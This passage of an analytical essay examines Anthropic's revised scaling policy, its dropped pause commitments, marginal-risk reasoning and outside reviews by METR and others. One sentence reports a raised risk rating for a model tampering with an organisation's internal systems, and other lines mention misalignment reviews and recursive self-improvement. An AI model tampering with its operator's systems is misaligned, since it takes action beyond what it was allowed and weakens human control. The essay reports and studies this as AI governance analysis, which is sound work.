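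Karnofsky also argued that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The safeguards Anthropic adopted in 2025 met this standard and led to much better filters. The higher levels did not meet it, because the company could probably have reached them in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. While the evidence of danger remained ambiguous, Karnofsky expected that pausing alone would look alarmist and encourage competitors.

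Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis in a personal capacity, disliked the change at first but became more positive. They prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, and they value the Risk Reports because they also cover some internal models. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. Anthropic would not face the same reaction if it reported that the risk was too high and defended the release anyway.

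Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute had found weaker pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta too, although it is unclear whether Anthropic's change influenced them.

The harshest critics objected that a promise is worthless if the company can withdraw it once it becomes hard to keep. A commitment to pause matters only when the company would rather continue. Many people had understood Anthropic's commitment as binding, and GovAI's analysis faults the company for not correcting them.

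The old exception already covered competitors with weak safeguards, so competitors' behaviour doesn't fully explain the change either. The main difference is that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and needed a reason to relax them, whereas it now starts from roughly its existing safeguards and needs a reason to go further.

Events since February give both sides some support. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed the missing filters and downgraded its February verdict. It also raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for risks such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In November it announced that it had met its automated research threshold. Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of candour. But the 2025 policy would have required security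 against theft by states after a comparable crossing, and the current policy does not.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the next model is six weeks late and that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work.

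The July version of the policy did not clearly require a pause. Outside the conditional commitments, Anthropic promised only to "strongly consider" one. The company therefore slowed down without a firm commitment to do so, which counts against the most pessimistic critics. But it chose the length of the delay, and nothing in the July policy clearly stops it from ending the pause early.

### Rules, standards and who applies them

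Legal scholars distinguish between rules, which specify in advance what conduct is allowed, and standards, which leave that to later judgement. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write but are easier to apply and predict. They also forbid some harmless conduct and permit some dangerous conduct, because nobody can foresee every case. Standards let decision-makers consider all the circumstances but take more work to apply each time. Rules therefore tend to work better when cases are frequent and similar, and standards when cases are rare and varied.

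By that reasoning, frontier models should be governed by a standard, because a developer releases only a few a year and they differ in ways that are hard to foresee. Thresholds can also be badly drafted. Magic's threshold on a public coding test soon stopped distinguishing dangerous models from ordinary ones, and the wording of OpenAI's autonomy condition left its meaning open to dispute.

However, a legal standard normally has an independent court to apply it. A developer that applies a standard to its own model is like a driver who decides whether their own speed was reasonable.

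A written safety argument can improve the risk estimate, but it leaves the developer to choose the cut-off for adding safeguards. Suppose everyone accepts a thorough argument that puts the chance that a model is hazardous at 10 percent. That is above the cut-off if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but below it if a miss is only 5 times as bad, as a developer that counts mainly its own losses might assume. A threshold set in advance at least fixes the cut-off before the developer has a finished model to sell.

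Fixed thresholds leave room for self-interest too, because the developer decides whether its model has crossed them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, a strict reading of the threshold would have given Anthropic a warning several months before its November announcement, while the risk was still low. A risk assessment alone would have missed that warning, but one would still have been needed to avoid exaggerating the immediate danger.

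### When competitors have similar models

A developer may also argue that its model adds little danger because similar ones are already available. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. Google's framework similarly allows weaker protection for a model's weights if other developers do the same.

The argument that a model adds little risk can be sound for one company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose the first model of some kind creates a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster, and four other developers then release similar models. Each of these adds only 0.2 percentage points, because attackers could already use the first, so each developer can truthfully call its contribution small. Together, the five models create a yearly risk of 1.8 percent. No developer has much reason to withdraw first, because doing so would reduce the total by only 0.2 points.

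Before Anthropic relies on this argument, it must acknowledge any significant risks its own models pose in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. If the industry's overall risk is high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument visible to outsiders, but everyone who approves it belongs to Anthropic's own management or governance.

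Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead may be hard to trigger. It applies only if Anthropic has a model past the automated research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The first condition has held since November. The second depends on competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to judge this.

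### Outside review

Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough, but its own policy requires much less. It requires outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Now that Anthropic has met the research threshold, the requirement should apply to any heavily redacted report on models past that threshold.

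Outside reviewers had quite different levels of access in early reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic shared extensive confidential data with METR for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because publishing it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers get a second opinion from people who saw the evidence, but they can't check the evidence themselves.

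Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require some outside scrutiny. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

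An embedded evaluator might notice a missing filter months before a Risk Report disclosed it, but an evaluator who can only report problems cannot stop a release. A regulator could have the power to stop releases and to set the tolerated level of risk, so that the developer no longer chose its own cut-off. The regulator would still depend on the developer for much of its evidence and, until risk estimates improve, would need some measure of capability to decide which models to examine and when.
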